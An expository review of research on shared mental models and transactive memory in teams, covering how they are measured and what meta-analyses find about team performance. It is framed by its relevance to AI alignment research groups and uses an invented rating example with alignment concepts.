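# Shared mental models in teams and what they imply for AI alignment research groups

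## What a shared mental model is and how it is measured

A shared mental model is the overlap among team members' mental models of the same thing, such as their task, the tools they use or the way they divide the work. Psychologists introduced the idea around 1990 to explain how expert crews could coordinate while hardly speaking. It has since become a common explanation of why some teams work better than others. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* surveys research on soldiers, medical staff, software developers and nuclear power crews.

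Shared mental models are also relevant to groups that work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. These groups tend to choose research problems based on a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause catastrophe. Colleagues who share a threat model can divide the work with less argument, but nobody yet knows which threat model is correct, so they may be dividing up the wrong work. Before such a team can decide whether its members should think alike, it needs to define what thinking alike means and how to measure it.

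### Origin of the idea

Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, psychologists who worked on team training for the US Navy, proposed the explanation in a 1990 conference paper and developed it with S. A. Converse in a 1993 book chapter. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) traces it to the pair's observation that expert teams could coordinate without communicating directly.

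*The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, by Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, sets out the proposed mechanism in two steps. Members use common knowledge to form expectations about what each teammate will do and need. They then act on those expectations, for instance by passing on information before anyone asks for it, so the team can skip most of the open discussion of strategy. Psychologists call this implicit coordination, and it should matter most when events move quickly. *Transforming Teams of Experts into Expert Teams* (Bisbey, Traylor and Salas, 2021) gives the example of a surgical team whose nurses and physicians, each expert in a different role, anticipate one another's needs and know whom to look to when a problem arises. Later studies have mostly found that teams with more similar models perform better, though how much better varies.

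The term "mental model" came from research on individuals who operate machines. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed how engineers and cognitive scientists used the term, found few explicit definitions, and proposed their own. They defined a mental model by its function, as the mechanism that lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing now, and predict what it will do next. A pilot with a good mental model of an autopilot can explain why the aircraft has begun to descend and predict what will happen if someone nudges the controls.

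Rouse and Morris warned that if "mental model" means no more than "knowledge," research on it will show only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks." They conceded that their own definition did not fully remove this problem, but it does narrow the subject to organized knowledge that supports explanation and prediction. Most researchers on teams have kept that emphasis and are more interested in how a person connects facts than in how many the person knows.

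### What members might share

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that members of an effective team share four mental models (summarized in Lim and Klein, 2006, *Team mental models and team performance*). The equipment model covers the technology the team uses. The task model, in this original, narrow sense, covers procedures, strategies and the conditions the team may meet. The team interaction model covers responsibilities, norms and patterns of interaction, and the team model covers what members know about one another's skills, attitudes, strengths and weaknesses.

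Most later researchers use two categories, task models and team models. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000) separated the two in an experiment in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions on a desktop combat simulator. Both terms are now usually defined more broadly than in that study. A task model is a member's understanding of the work's goals, procedures and tools, and how they connect. A team model is a member's understanding of who does what, how members depend on each other and how they interact.

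Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022) object to the merger in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* because the team model combines knowing how members should communicate with knowing who has particular expertise, which they consider different things. They restored the four original categories, slightly altered, and added a fifth for members' shared understanding of when work has to happen. The objection has some force for a research group, whose members might agree entirely on who knows what but disagree about when a result is due.

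All these models describe standing knowledge, which members bring to the work. Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Team Knowledge*, distinguish it from a situation model, a member's understanding of what is happening now. A situation model draws on standing knowledge but has to change as events do. A member can have good standing knowledge and still misunderstand the current situation. In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 became so preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft flew into the Florida Everglades. The crew presumably knew how an autopilot worked, but Stout and colleagues cite the crash as a failure of situational awareness.

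Team members' mental models do not need to overlap completely, either. Stout and colleagues describe a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot does not need to know in detail how the radar works, but does need to know when the radar scope fails to show a crucial piece of flight information, so that the pilot can supply it. Cooke and colleagues trace part of the confusion on this point to the word "share," which can mean to hold in common, as people share a belief, or to divide up, as they share a dessert. The second meaning is the basis of a related concept, transactive memory, in which members divide knowledge among themselves and are all aware of who knows what. In a design team with transactive memory, members know that one colleague is the expert on user interfaces and another on hardware, and take their questions to the right person.

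### Similarity and accuracy

Similarity is how closely members' mental models match one another, whether or not the models are correct. Accuracy is how closely they match a reference model, usually one that researchers have built from experts' knowledge. The definition that Cannon-Bowers and Salas favored combines the two, because it describes knowledge that lets members form "accurate explanations and expectations" for the task, so researchers who measure shared models have had to separate them.

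Lim and Klein distinguish the similarity of mental models from their accuracy because soldiers who share a misguided view of the team's priorities may coordinate smoothly, with few conflicts, while pursuing a secondary goal. If every member's model is highly accurate, the models must also be similar, but very similar models can all be wrong. Across the 71 Singapore Armed Forces infantry teams that Lim and Klein studied, teams with more similar task models usually had more accurate ones (a correlation of 0.57, on a scale explained below), and the correlation for team models was 0.53. A high similarity score is therefore some evidence of accuracy among soldiers who have all been through the same training program, but it would be weaker evidence where no such program exists.

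Assessing accuracy, unlike assessing similarity, requires a definitive standard to compare against, as Cooke and colleagues point out. No such expert reference exists for AI risk.

### From ratings to a score

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say or do. One of the most common methods uses paired ratings, and Lim and Klein's field study is an example.

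The first step is to choose the concepts. Lim and Klein asked five officers with long experience of training and evaluating such teams what made the teams effective. They reduced the answers to 14 statements about the task (for example, that members understand the battlefield situation) and 14 about the team (for example, that members trust each other). Each soldier then rated how related every pair of statements within each list was, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). A list of n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so each list required 91 ratings, for a total of 182. The pattern of ratings serves as a proxy for the person's mental model because it shows which ideas that person considers related.

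Next, researchers compare the members' ratings two people at a time. The simplest tool is a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is +1 when the lists rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one list falls in exact proportion as the other rises. To compute r, researchers subtract each person's average from that person's ratings, multiply the two people's corresponding results, and add up the products. They then divide this total by the square root of the product of the two people's sums of squared deviations, which keeps r between −1 and +1. The team's similarity score is the average r over all pairs of members.

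To measure accuracy, researchers have experts complete the same exercise. Lim and Klein used three army captains with at least five years' service, averaged their models, and compared each soldier's model with that average. The captains did not agree completely. On an index from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.71 for their task models and 0.59 for their team models.

An invented example with three alignment researchers shows what such scores can miss. The researchers rate all six pairs of four concepts: output monitoring (checking what an AI system writes and does), deception (the system misleading the people who oversee it), training reward (the score the system learns to earn) and interpretability (the study of a system's internal workings). The last column is a reference model, assumed for the example.

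| Concept pair | A | B | C | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output monitoring and deception | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Output monitoring and training reward | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Training reward and deception | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Output monitoring and interpretability | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Deception and interpretability | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Training reward and interpretability | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A and B link deception to output monitoring and see little connection between deception and the training reward. C does nearly the opposite, linking deception to the reward and to interpretability. A and B clearly have a different threat model from C.

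Each researcher's ratings average 4. Subtracting 4 from A's ratings leaves 3, 2, −2, 1, −3 and −1, and subtracting it from B's leaves 2, 3, −3, 1, −2 and −1. The products of the paired remainders add up to 26, the scaling term is 28, and 26/28 gives a correlation of 0.93. The same steps give −0.96 for A and C, and −0.96 for B and C. The team's average is −0.33. Two of the researchers agree closely and the third is opposed to both, but anyone who saw only the average would probably picture three people in mild disagreement.

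Over the six pairs, A's and B's ratings each differ from the reference by 3.33 points on average, and C's by 0.67, so the two members who agree with each other are both much less accurate than C. If C left, the group's similarity score would rise from −0.33 to 0.93, but its average error would also rise, from 2.44 points to 3.33. A manager who tracked only similarity would record this as a large improvement.

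A real team's average can also hide differences between its members. Lim and Klein report the correlations for all 28 pairs in one eight-man team, and they average about 0.25. Six of the men correlate with one another at about 0.42 on average. The other two don't correlate above 0.17 with anyone, including each other. Because the team average describes neither the six nor the two, it is worth checking the full table of pairs before relying on a team score.

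### Other methods

Correlation can miss consistent differences between members' ratings. If one member rates three pairs 1, 2 and 3 and a colleague rates them 5, 6 and 7, their ratings have a correlation of +1 even though they differ by four points on every pair. Some researchers therefore measure the distance between ratings, or how closely members' absolute ratings agree.

Others first convert the ratings into a network. Pathfinder, the program that Lim and Klein used, keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no indirect route is shorter. In their illustration, where lower numbers mean more closely related concepts, A and B are at distance 1, B and C at 3, and A and C at 5. The route from A to C through B has length 4, so the program drops the direct link between A and C and keeps the other two. This is meant to remove noise and leave the most important connections. The similarity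 between two people is the number of links their networks share divided by the number of different links that appear in either network. If one network has four links and the other has only three of those four, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. The Singaporean teams averaged only 0.20 for both task and team models, which means that after ten weeks together, two typical members of a team had about a fifth of their links in common.

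To make a concept map, participants arrange a given set of concepts, often into the order in which the team should act, and researchers count the links that two maps share. In causal maps, participants also state whether one concept influences another, how strongly, and whether it raises or lowers it. This would matter for the invented researchers above, because a rating of 6 for "training reward and deception" does not show whether C thinks the reward causes the deception. Lim and Klein acknowledge the same limit in their own data. In all these methods the researcher usually supplies the concepts. The main alternative is to interview people, or record them at work, and code the concepts they bring up unprompted. This reduces the researcher's influence but makes members harder to compare.

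The quickest method is an agreement scale, a questionnaire on which members mark how far they agree with statements about the task or the team. Van Rensburg and colleagues class these scales as measures of perceived sharing. The scales take minutes to fill in and suit almost any team, whereas paired ratings require a detailed analysis of the job. But members may believe they agree when they do not. A and C could both mark "strongly agree" beside "we have a common understanding of the risk" and discover that they understood the risk differently only when they had to pick an experiment.

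### How the method changes the result

In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) tested whether the choice of method affects what researchers find. Their meta-analysis pooled the results of 23 earlier studies, with 1,511 groups in total. All 23 measured similarity, and they left out work that dealt only with accuracy.

Their results, like many in this field, are corrected correlations, written ρ (rho). A meta-analysis first averages the correlations from separate studies, giving larger studies more weight. That average is usually too low because the measures contain random error, which pulls correlations toward zero. For example, the same team would score a little differently on another day. The correction divides the average by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. ρ therefore estimates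 the correlation that researchers would find with perfectly reliable measures.

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues pooled studies of the link between team performance and team cognition, a broad category that includes both shared mental models and transactive memory. They report an average r of 0.30 and a ρ of 0.35. If cognition and performance scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that a team in the top half on cognition has about a 61 percent chance of being in the top half on performance, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The correlation alone cannot establish which causes the other.

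The 95 percent confidence interval for this average, 0.31 to 0.39, measures how precisely the studies estimate it. The 80 percent credibility interval, 0.16 to 0.55, measures how much the true relationship appears to vary from one setting to another, so it is more useful for judging what to expect in a particular team.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus looked at two outcomes, team process and team performance. Process is what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up. Performance is how well the team meets its objectives. The table gives ρ for the main methods, with the number of correlations behind each figure in parentheses. The rows overlap because Pathfinder is a way of analyzing ratings that researchers have already collected.

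| Measure of similarity | ρ with team process | ρ with team performance |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | 0.22 (17) | 0.33 (19) |
| Paired ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires and rating scales | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| Pathfinder networks | 0.31 (3) | 0.31 (5) |

Teams with more similar mental models tended to perform better, whichever method researchers used to measure similarity. Similarity was also associated with better team process when the measures captured how members connect ideas, but questionnaires showed essentially no such relationship. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that the content of members' knowledge predicts only performance, while its structure predicts both performance and process, and they recommend methods that capture structure.

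The broad contrast is more trustworthy than the individual figures. The questionnaire result for process has a credibility interval from −0.52 to 0.43, so its average of about zero may combine studies that point in opposite directions. The interval for paired ratings has no width, running from 0.27 to 0.27. Six small studies can produce such an interval when their results happen to differ no more than chance would predict, so it does not show that the estimate is very precise. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus urge readers not to draw fine distinctions between methods from so few studies.

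Direct comparisons of the methods give further reason for caution. Lim and Klein scored the same ratings from five of their teams by both Pathfinder and correlation, and the two sets of scores agreed closely, at 0.88. But *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes three earlier studies that gave the same people different kinds of task, such as paired ratings and concept maps or rankings of importance. The results did not agree well enough in any of these studies to suggest that the methods were measuring the same thing. Langan-Fox, Code and Langfield-Smith (2000), in *Team mental models*, had already judged the best method unclear. Two studies of "shared mental models" can therefore reach different results simply because they put different questions to their teams.

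## The case that shared models help teams coordinate

The argument for shared mental models began with the observation that when work speeds up, good teams often ask each other for less and still perform well. Researchers could see this without measuring anyone's mental model. *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams* (Hoeft, 2006) traces the finding to a 1989 experiment in which Kleinman and Serfaty gave two-person teams a task that involved assigning resources and varied its speed. At the highest speed, the partners made far fewer requests, yet their performance held steady. In the better teams, almost every transfer of resources at that speed came without a request. Kleinman and Serfaty called this implicit coordination and attributed it to "mutual mental models" that let each partner anticipate the other's needs.

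### Why matching models should save talk

Asking a colleague for information or help takes time and attention from both people, and a team under pressure has little of either to spare. Implicit coordination should save much of that time and attention.

In Hoeft's account of the process, one member does something useful without being asked, a second member notices it, interprets it correctly and acts on it, and the team's coordination improves. Suppose one person is planning a drone's route and another is planning a ground vehicle's. The drone planner learns that a bridge is blocked and says so. The vehicle planner has to notice the message, realize that it rules out the current route, and draw a new one. If the two understand the task differently, the drone planner may report something irrelevant, or the vehicle planner may not know what to do with a report that matters.

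Shared models should also help a team catch mistakes. Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers, in *Teamwork in multi-person systems* (2000), argue that members who have them are better at monitoring teammates' work, diagnosing deficiencies and providing support. A colleague's mistake is easier to see if you know what the colleague should be doing. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse concluded in their 1993 chapter that teams without shared models are more likely to perform poorly or fail, and that such models should "be fostered among team members as much as possible."

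Several later studies of communication fit this account. Serfaty, Entin and Volpe (1993) put teams under uncertainty, ambiguity and time pressure. The teams that kept error rates very low were the ones that began to offer much more information without being asked. Orasanu (1990) found that good airline captains communicated less during busy periods and requested less information, while weaker captains requested more.

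Researchers often summarize such behavior as an anticipation ratio, the number of transfers divided by the number of requests. A member who passes on twelve pieces of information and receives four requests has a ratio of 3. Hoeft warns that the ratio can rise because requests fall or because transfers increase, and these changes may come from different people at different times.

A more serious problem is that most of these researchers recorded only what teams said and did, then inferred the shared models from the same communication the models were supposed to explain. A proper test has to measure the models separately.

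### Tests that measured the models

Mathieu and colleagues did this in their 2000 flight-simulator experiment with 56 pairs of undergraduates. Each student rated pairs of concepts for the task and for the team. The researchers scored the overlap between partners' ratings with a method that *Evaluating shared mental model measures* identifies as the quadratic assignment procedure. This procedure lays out each person's ratings as a square grid, with the same concepts along both edges, and correlates the matching cells. To test whether a match could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the order of the concepts in one grid and checks how often the shuffled grid matches the other as well as the original did. An ordinary significance test would be misleading because ratings that involve the same concept are not independent.

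The researchers assessed team process in terms of communication, cooperation, and strategy formation and coordination. Pairs with more similar models, of either the task or the team, went on to show better process and performance. Process fully mediated the link between similarity and performance, which means that once the analysis took process into account, similarity had no detectable further connection with performance. This is what the theory predicts, since it holds that thinking alike helps two pilots only if it changes how they fly together.

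Later results were mixed. According to Hoeft's review, a 2005 study by Mathieu and colleagues found that similar task models predicted better process, which accounted for only part of their effect on performance. Similar team models predicted neither process nor performance. Seven of the ten results that Hoeft lists on similarity and process are positive. Similarity may also affect how much good process helps, as well as whether teams have it. *Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships* followed teams using a construction-planning program and found that good process improved performance more when members had similar teamwork models.

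Planning together is an obvious way to build shared models. In *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance* (1999), Stout, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues found that teams that planned more effectively had more similar models, communicated more efficiently under high workload and coordinated better. The better teams also offered more information in advance when they were busy.

This study appears to show every link in the mechanism but one. As Hoeft points out, the similarity of members' models was not significantly related to how often they offered information in advance. Waller, Gupta and Giambatista (2004) found something similar in nuclear power plant crews. The better crews spent less effort collecting information, but this was not significantly related to how their shared models developed. Both studies found the communication pattern that the theory predicts without being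 able to link it to shared models.

Zhou (2017), in *Planning and Team Shared Mental Models as Predictors of Team Collaborative Processes*, found a more complete chain of associations in a firefighting simulation. Teams that planned better had more similar task models, teams with more similar task models showed more backup behavior (devoting one's own resources to helping a teammate), and teams with more backup behavior performed better. Zhou also measured implicit coordination, but the chain the data supported ran through backup behavior. The evidence that teams with similar models work together well is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so by silently anticipating one another.

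### The average across studies

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, pooled 231 correlations from 65 independent studies, covering 3,738 groups and roughly 18,000 people. It was much larger than their study of measures from the same year. Team cognition includes transactive memory as well as shared mental models, so the table shows the results for similarity separately.

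| Relationship with team performance | ρ | 80% credibility interval | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All team cognition | 0.38 | 0.17 to 0.59 | 60 |
| All team cognition, objective measures | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.50 | 39 |
| All team cognition, subjective measures | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 19 |
| Similarity of mental models | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.54 | 28 |
| Similarity, objective measures | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 20 |
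| Similarity, subjective measures | 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.71 | 8 |

Objective measures include simulation scores and the number of targets destroyed. Subjective measures are ratings by supervisors or by the teams themselves. The figure for ratings may be higher partly because supervisors who see a team working smoothly assume that its results are good. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also offer a more favorable explanation, that ratings depend less on events outside the team's control. The objective figures are the safer guide to how much a team gets done, and they are still clearly positive.

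Selective publication is unlikely to explain the overall result. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that it would take 396 missing studies with null results to bring the average of 0.38 down to 0.05.

They also asked whether team cognition helps predict performance beyond other features of a good team. Cohesion and behavioral process together explained 11.6 percent of the variance in performance between teams. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 percent, a substantial gain of 6.8 percentage points, although more than four-fifths of the variance remains unexplained. The gain reflects team cognition of all kinds, so it cannot all be credited to shared models.

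These figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that similarity affects performance only through process. If that were so, the correlation between similarity and performance should equal the correlation between similarity and process (0.33 in the meta-analysis) multiplied by the correlation between process and performance (0.29, which the meta-analysis takes from earlier research). That product is about 0.10, but the observed correlation is 0.30. This is only a rough check because the estimates come from different sets of studies. Still, it suggests that similarity is connected to performance in some way that the usual measures of process don't capture. The connection could be silent coordination, which is hard for an observer to record, or some other advantage that like-minded teams happen to have.

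The credibility interval for similarity is wide, from 0.05 to 0.54. If the true correlations in different settings follow a bell curve, about a tenth are below 0.05 and a tenth are above 0.54. At the low end, a team in the top half on similarity has about a 52 percent chance of being in the top half on performance. That chance rises to 60 percent at the average correlation of 0.30 and 68 percent at the high end. Random error and unreliable measurement account for only about a third of the variation between studies. Most of the rest probably reflects real differences in the teams, their tasks or how researchers measured their models.

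DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus treat a relationship as general if its credibility interval excludes zero, and the interval for similarity and performance narrowly does. An advocate can therefore fairly say that similar models go with better performance in most settings. But a manager deciding whether to spend a week getting a team to agree would want to know which kind of setting the team is in, which the average does not show.

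Later syntheses have not changed the broad picture. The 2017 update by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, which nearly doubled the database, produced the ρ of 0.35 quoted earlier. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) pooled 107 independent studies and found an overall correlation with performance of 0.35, again for team cognition of all kinds, with a range of 0.22 to 0.42 depending on the kind of team. This seems to be the latest broad average, as more recent work is narrower. *Understanding Shared Mental Models in Virtual Teams* (2025) is a systematic review of remote teams, and *Measurement Matters* (2026) is a meta-analysis of transactive memory.

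### Whether agreement comes before good performance

The main objection is that most of the evidence is correlational. A team that does well may come to agree because it has found something that works, while a failing team argues about what went wrong. Supporters of the theory such as DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus accept part of this. They quote Kozlowski and Ilgen's summary, "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process," and expect influence in both directions.

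A third factor could also produce both agreement and success. In *Sharing time and goals in dyads*, Van Rensburg, Santos and de Jong (2023) found that perceived similarity statistically accounted for a link between how long two people had worked together and how well they performed. But time together also brings practice and trust, which might improve performance whether or not the partners think alike.

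The order of measurement slightly strengthens the case that shared models help teams coordinate. In the flight simulation, the similarity of teammates' models predicted subsequent team process and performance, so the later results cannot have caused the earlier agreement. However, more capable pairs might have both agreed sooner and flown better.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared experiments with other studies and found that the similarity and accuracy of teams' mental models, taken together, had almost the same correlation with performance in both (0.31 and 0.32). But the experiments don't necessarily show that sharing a model improves performance, because an experimenter may randomly assign teams to different training or workloads and only measure how similar their models turn out to be.

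To answer the objection, researchers have to vary how similar team members' models are, for example by comparing teams that already differ. *Outcomes of Shared Mental Models of Team Members in Cross Training* reports that 11 seasoned teams of navy cadets outperformed 12 newly formed ones in the same naval scenarios. The study treats the seasoned teams as having shared models, but they had also worked together before, so the result is weak evidence about the models themselves.

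Cross-training, in which members learn one another's jobs, is a better way to study shared models because researchers can decide which teams receive it. Marks, Sabella, Burke and Zaccaro (2002), whose work Hoeft reviews, ran two such experiments, with 45 and 49 teams. In both, cross-training made members' models of how the team interacts more similar, and coordination mediated the link between similarity and performance. This shows that training can produce agreement without the team having to succeed first.

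Evidence that cross-training helps teams does not show that having similar mental models caused the benefit, because people who learn each other's jobs also know more. In Sabella's dissertation, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, cross-training made team models both more similar and more accurate. Only accuracy predicted how well the teams coordinated, and neither accuracy nor similarity predicted backup behavior.

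Hoeft's own experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of similarity. Sixty pairs planned routes for an aerial drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. In some pairs, both partners received the same training. In others, they received different versions, and neither version produced better models on average. Hoeft separately varied whether partners were told that their training matched. As intended, partners with the same training gave more similar answers about which strategies were best. But they were no more likely than the others to act on information a partner had volunteered, and they acknowledged it less often.

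Partners who understand each other may have less need to say "got it," which could explain the missing acknowledgments. But the theory also predicts that such partners will make more use of what they receive, and the pairs with similar models did not. The pairs were formed only for the study, so similarity might matter more in teams with a longer history.

Pairs with a false belief about their training, whether they wrongly thought it matched or wrongly thought it differed, talked most about how to use the information. They also tended to exchange more information, or more important information. Pairs with higher-quality models averaged 30.1 points on the same measure of exchange, against 22.2 for the rest. However, Hoeft measured model quality rather than assigning it, so more capable people may have both formed better models and shared information more effectively.

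## The case that teams need complementary knowledge and practice together

In Hoeft's experiment, partners with the same training did not make better use of each other's information. This is consistent with the views of some psychologists, who accept that what a team knows affects how it performs but doubt that the benefit comes mainly from members knowing the same things. Those who study transactive memory argue that members should specialize and know whom to ask. Others argue that a team thinks through its members' interactions, so researchers should study those interactions rather than what is in each member's head.

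### Knowing whom to ask

The social psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the theory of transactive memory in the 1980s to explain how couples remember things. One partner may not know where the candles are but can find them in a blackout by asking the other. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, compare such a couple to linked computers with separate memories. Neither computer stores everything, but each keeps a brief directory of what the other holds.

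People first guess who knows what from stereotypes about age or sex, then improve those guesses. They may agree that one partner will handle the bills, notice that the other knows more about animals, or remember who took the phone call about the party. In a separate paper, Wegner describes three processes that keep the system working. Members learn who knows what, pass new information to the person responsible for it, and use what they know about each other's knowledge to plan how to find it again. In a research group, this might mean sending a new interpretability paper to the one colleague who follows the subject, and asking that colleague about it three months later.

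Wegner and colleagues tested the theory on 59 dating couples, pairing each participant with either their own partner or a stranger of the opposite sex. The pairs silently studied 64 sentences from seven fields, such as food, history and television, and tried to remember an underlined word or phrase in each. They expected to be tested together, but the researchers separated them and counted the items that at least one of the two recalled. Real couples averaged 31.4 items and strangers 27.6, a modest difference that was barely significant on a one-tailed test.

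Other pairs received instructions about which fields each person should remember. Strangers with these instructions recalled 30.1 items, but real couples recalled 23.8. Wegner and colleagues had predicted this drop because the imposed plan would interfere with the couples' existing division of labor. When asked who knew more about each of the seven fields, real couples agreed on 5.5 of them on average, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 by chance. A manager who assigns specialties to an established research group could cause similar confusion, at least until the members adjust.

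### Learning the work together

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) applied the theory to work groups by teaching people to assemble a radio, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and then build a radio. Those who had learned together stayed together, while those who had learned alone joined new groups. The groups that had learned together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

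To find out why, the researchers analyzed videotapes of the groups at work. They looked for three signs of transactive memory:

- Specialization: members remember different parts of the task.
- Credibility: members trust what their colleagues know.
- Coordination: members work together efficiently.

Liang and colleagues concluded that joint training helped mainly by developing transactive memory. But the training probably also gave members more similar models of the procedure, so the experiment does not show that specialization matters more than agreement.

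Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, turned the three signs into a 15-item questionnaire and tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. The questionnaire made transactive memory much easier to study in real workplaces, where researchers can rarely control what each person learns.

However, the questionnaire is easy to misread. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, stress that specialization, credibility and coordination are signs of transactive memory, not its components. The components are members' knowledge, including their common directory, and the processes they use to store and retrieve it. A team may coordinate well because it follows a strict schedule or has a clear hierarchy, so a high coordination score is weak evidence of transactive memory unless the other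 two signs are also present.

Lewis and Herndon also object that the common definition of transactive memory, "a shared understanding of who knows what," leaves out the requirement that members know different things. If five researchers have all read the same papers, knowing exactly who has read what adds almost nothing to what each of them could do alone.

Team members also need to be right about who knows what. Austin (2003), in *Transactive memory in organizational groups*, studied established groups at a large apparel and sporting goods company. Austin measured transactive memory by how much relevant knowledge each group had, how specialized its members were, whether they agreed on who the experts were, and whether they were right. Groups with stronger transactive memory for their tasks performed better, which suggests that the benefit extends beyond newly formed laboratory groups.

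### Which kind of knowledge predicts more

The 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared the two traditions. Its complementary knowledge category consisted of studies of transactive memory, and its shared mental models category included measures of both similarity and accuracy. In 2017, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues repeated the comparison with more studies, and one of the rankings reversed. The table gives ρ, with the number of correlations in parentheses.

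| Relationship | 2010 | 2017 | 95% confidence interval, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary knowledge and performance | 0.44 (26) | 0.29 (62) | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Shared or accurate models and performance | 0.32 (33) | 0.39 (55) | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Complementary knowledge and process | 0.62 (10) | 0.44 (14) | 0.26 to 0.63 |
| Shared or accurate models and process | 0.29 (15) | 0.32 (31) | 0.26 to 0.38 |

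DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) found that complementary knowledge was the stronger predictor of both outcomes. They thought this made sense for teams that combine several professions. Members of such a team may not need to know everything their colleagues know, as long as they know their own fields and whom to ask about the rest.

But only four of the 65 studies in that meta-analysis examined both transactive memory and shared mental models, so it mostly compared different teams doing different tasks. A difference in the tasks could therefore look like a difference between the two kinds of knowledge.

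The way researchers measured transactive memory also affected the result. Studies that used a global measure, which typically includes coordination, found a correlation of 0.68 with team process, while studies that measured only specialization found 0.55. Coordination is itself part of team process, so some of the higher figure may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice. The correlation with performance was 0.47 for global measures and 0.35 for specialization alone, barely above the 0.32 for shared models. Lewis and Herndon would reply, fairly, that specialization alone is not transactive memory, but that makes the 2010 result weak evidence for the value of specialization by itself.

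In the 2017 update, shared models predicted performance more strongly than complementary knowledge did (0.39 against 0.29), and each figure lies outside the other's confidence interval. Complementary knowledge was still the stronger predictor of process, but that lead is much less certain because its confidence interval, 0.26 to 0.63, includes the estimate for shared models. The 80 percent credibility interval is wider still, from 0.02 to 0.86, so the link between knowing whom to ask and better teamwork may be strong in some settings and almost absent in others.

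Before correction for measurement error, the average correlation between complementary knowledge and performance was 0.37 across 1,510 teams in 2010 and 0.25 across 3,766 teams in 2017. If the update kept all the older results unchanged, the average in the 2,256 added teams was (3,766 × 0.25 − 1,510 × 0.37) / 2,256, or about 0.17. The same calculation for shared models gives about 0.37. By this rough estimate, the newer studies taken alone clearly reverse the old ranking, with shared models correlating more strongly with performance than complementary knowledge does.

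Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams may now depend more on a common understanding of the problem because they are more specialized and more often spread across several places. They cite a study of combat teams in which agreement on goals mattered more than specialized expertise. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and one would also expect specialized teams to gain the most from knowing whom to ask. Changes in the tasks or measures that researchers chose could also explain the reversal.

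The update also has reporting problems. Its text and table assign the numbers of correlations to the two performance figures in opposite ways (the table above follows the paper's table). The paper also gives a total of 4,943 teams, but its main performance analysis includes 7,775. These discrepancies don't change the reported averages, but they are a reason not to treat the new ranking as final.

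Later writers still cite the 2010 ranking, so a claim that transactive memory predicts performance better than shared models may be based on figures that the same research group has since revised. Together, the two meta-analyses support only the conclusion that teams tend to perform better when they have either kind of knowledge. Nobody has established which matters more.

### Thinking as something a team does

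Both traditions usually treat a team's cognition as knowledge its members hold, whether shared or divided among them. Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013) reject this starting point in *Interactive Team Cognition*. Nancy Cooke had earlier worked within the older approach, as lead author of the 2000 paper on measuring team knowledge.

*Team Cognition as Interaction* summarizes the theory that team cognition is an activity that resides in the interactions between members and takes place in a particular context. Researchers should therefore measure it at the level of the team, and not expect to capture it by adding up or comparing what individuals know.

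In the example of the two route planners, a researcher who studies shared models might ask the drone planner and the vehicle planner to rate how roads, bridges and routes are related, then correlate their answers. A researcher who follows the interactive theory would watch what happens when the drone planner discovers that the bridge is blocked, checking whether the vehicle planner hears about it in time and whether the route changes. The two planners could give closely matching ratings and still fail to change the route because neither thought to speak to the other.

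According to the theory, practicing together should help because interaction is a skill that people cannot fully learn alone. The radio experiment fits this explanation as well as it fits transactive memory.

Wegner's couples are harder to explain with the theory. Partners studied without talking and took the test in separate rooms, yet real couples still did better than pairs of strangers when they were free to divide the work themselves. The couples had presumably built their directories of who knew what over years together, but during the experiment their advantage had to come from what each partner already knew about the other.

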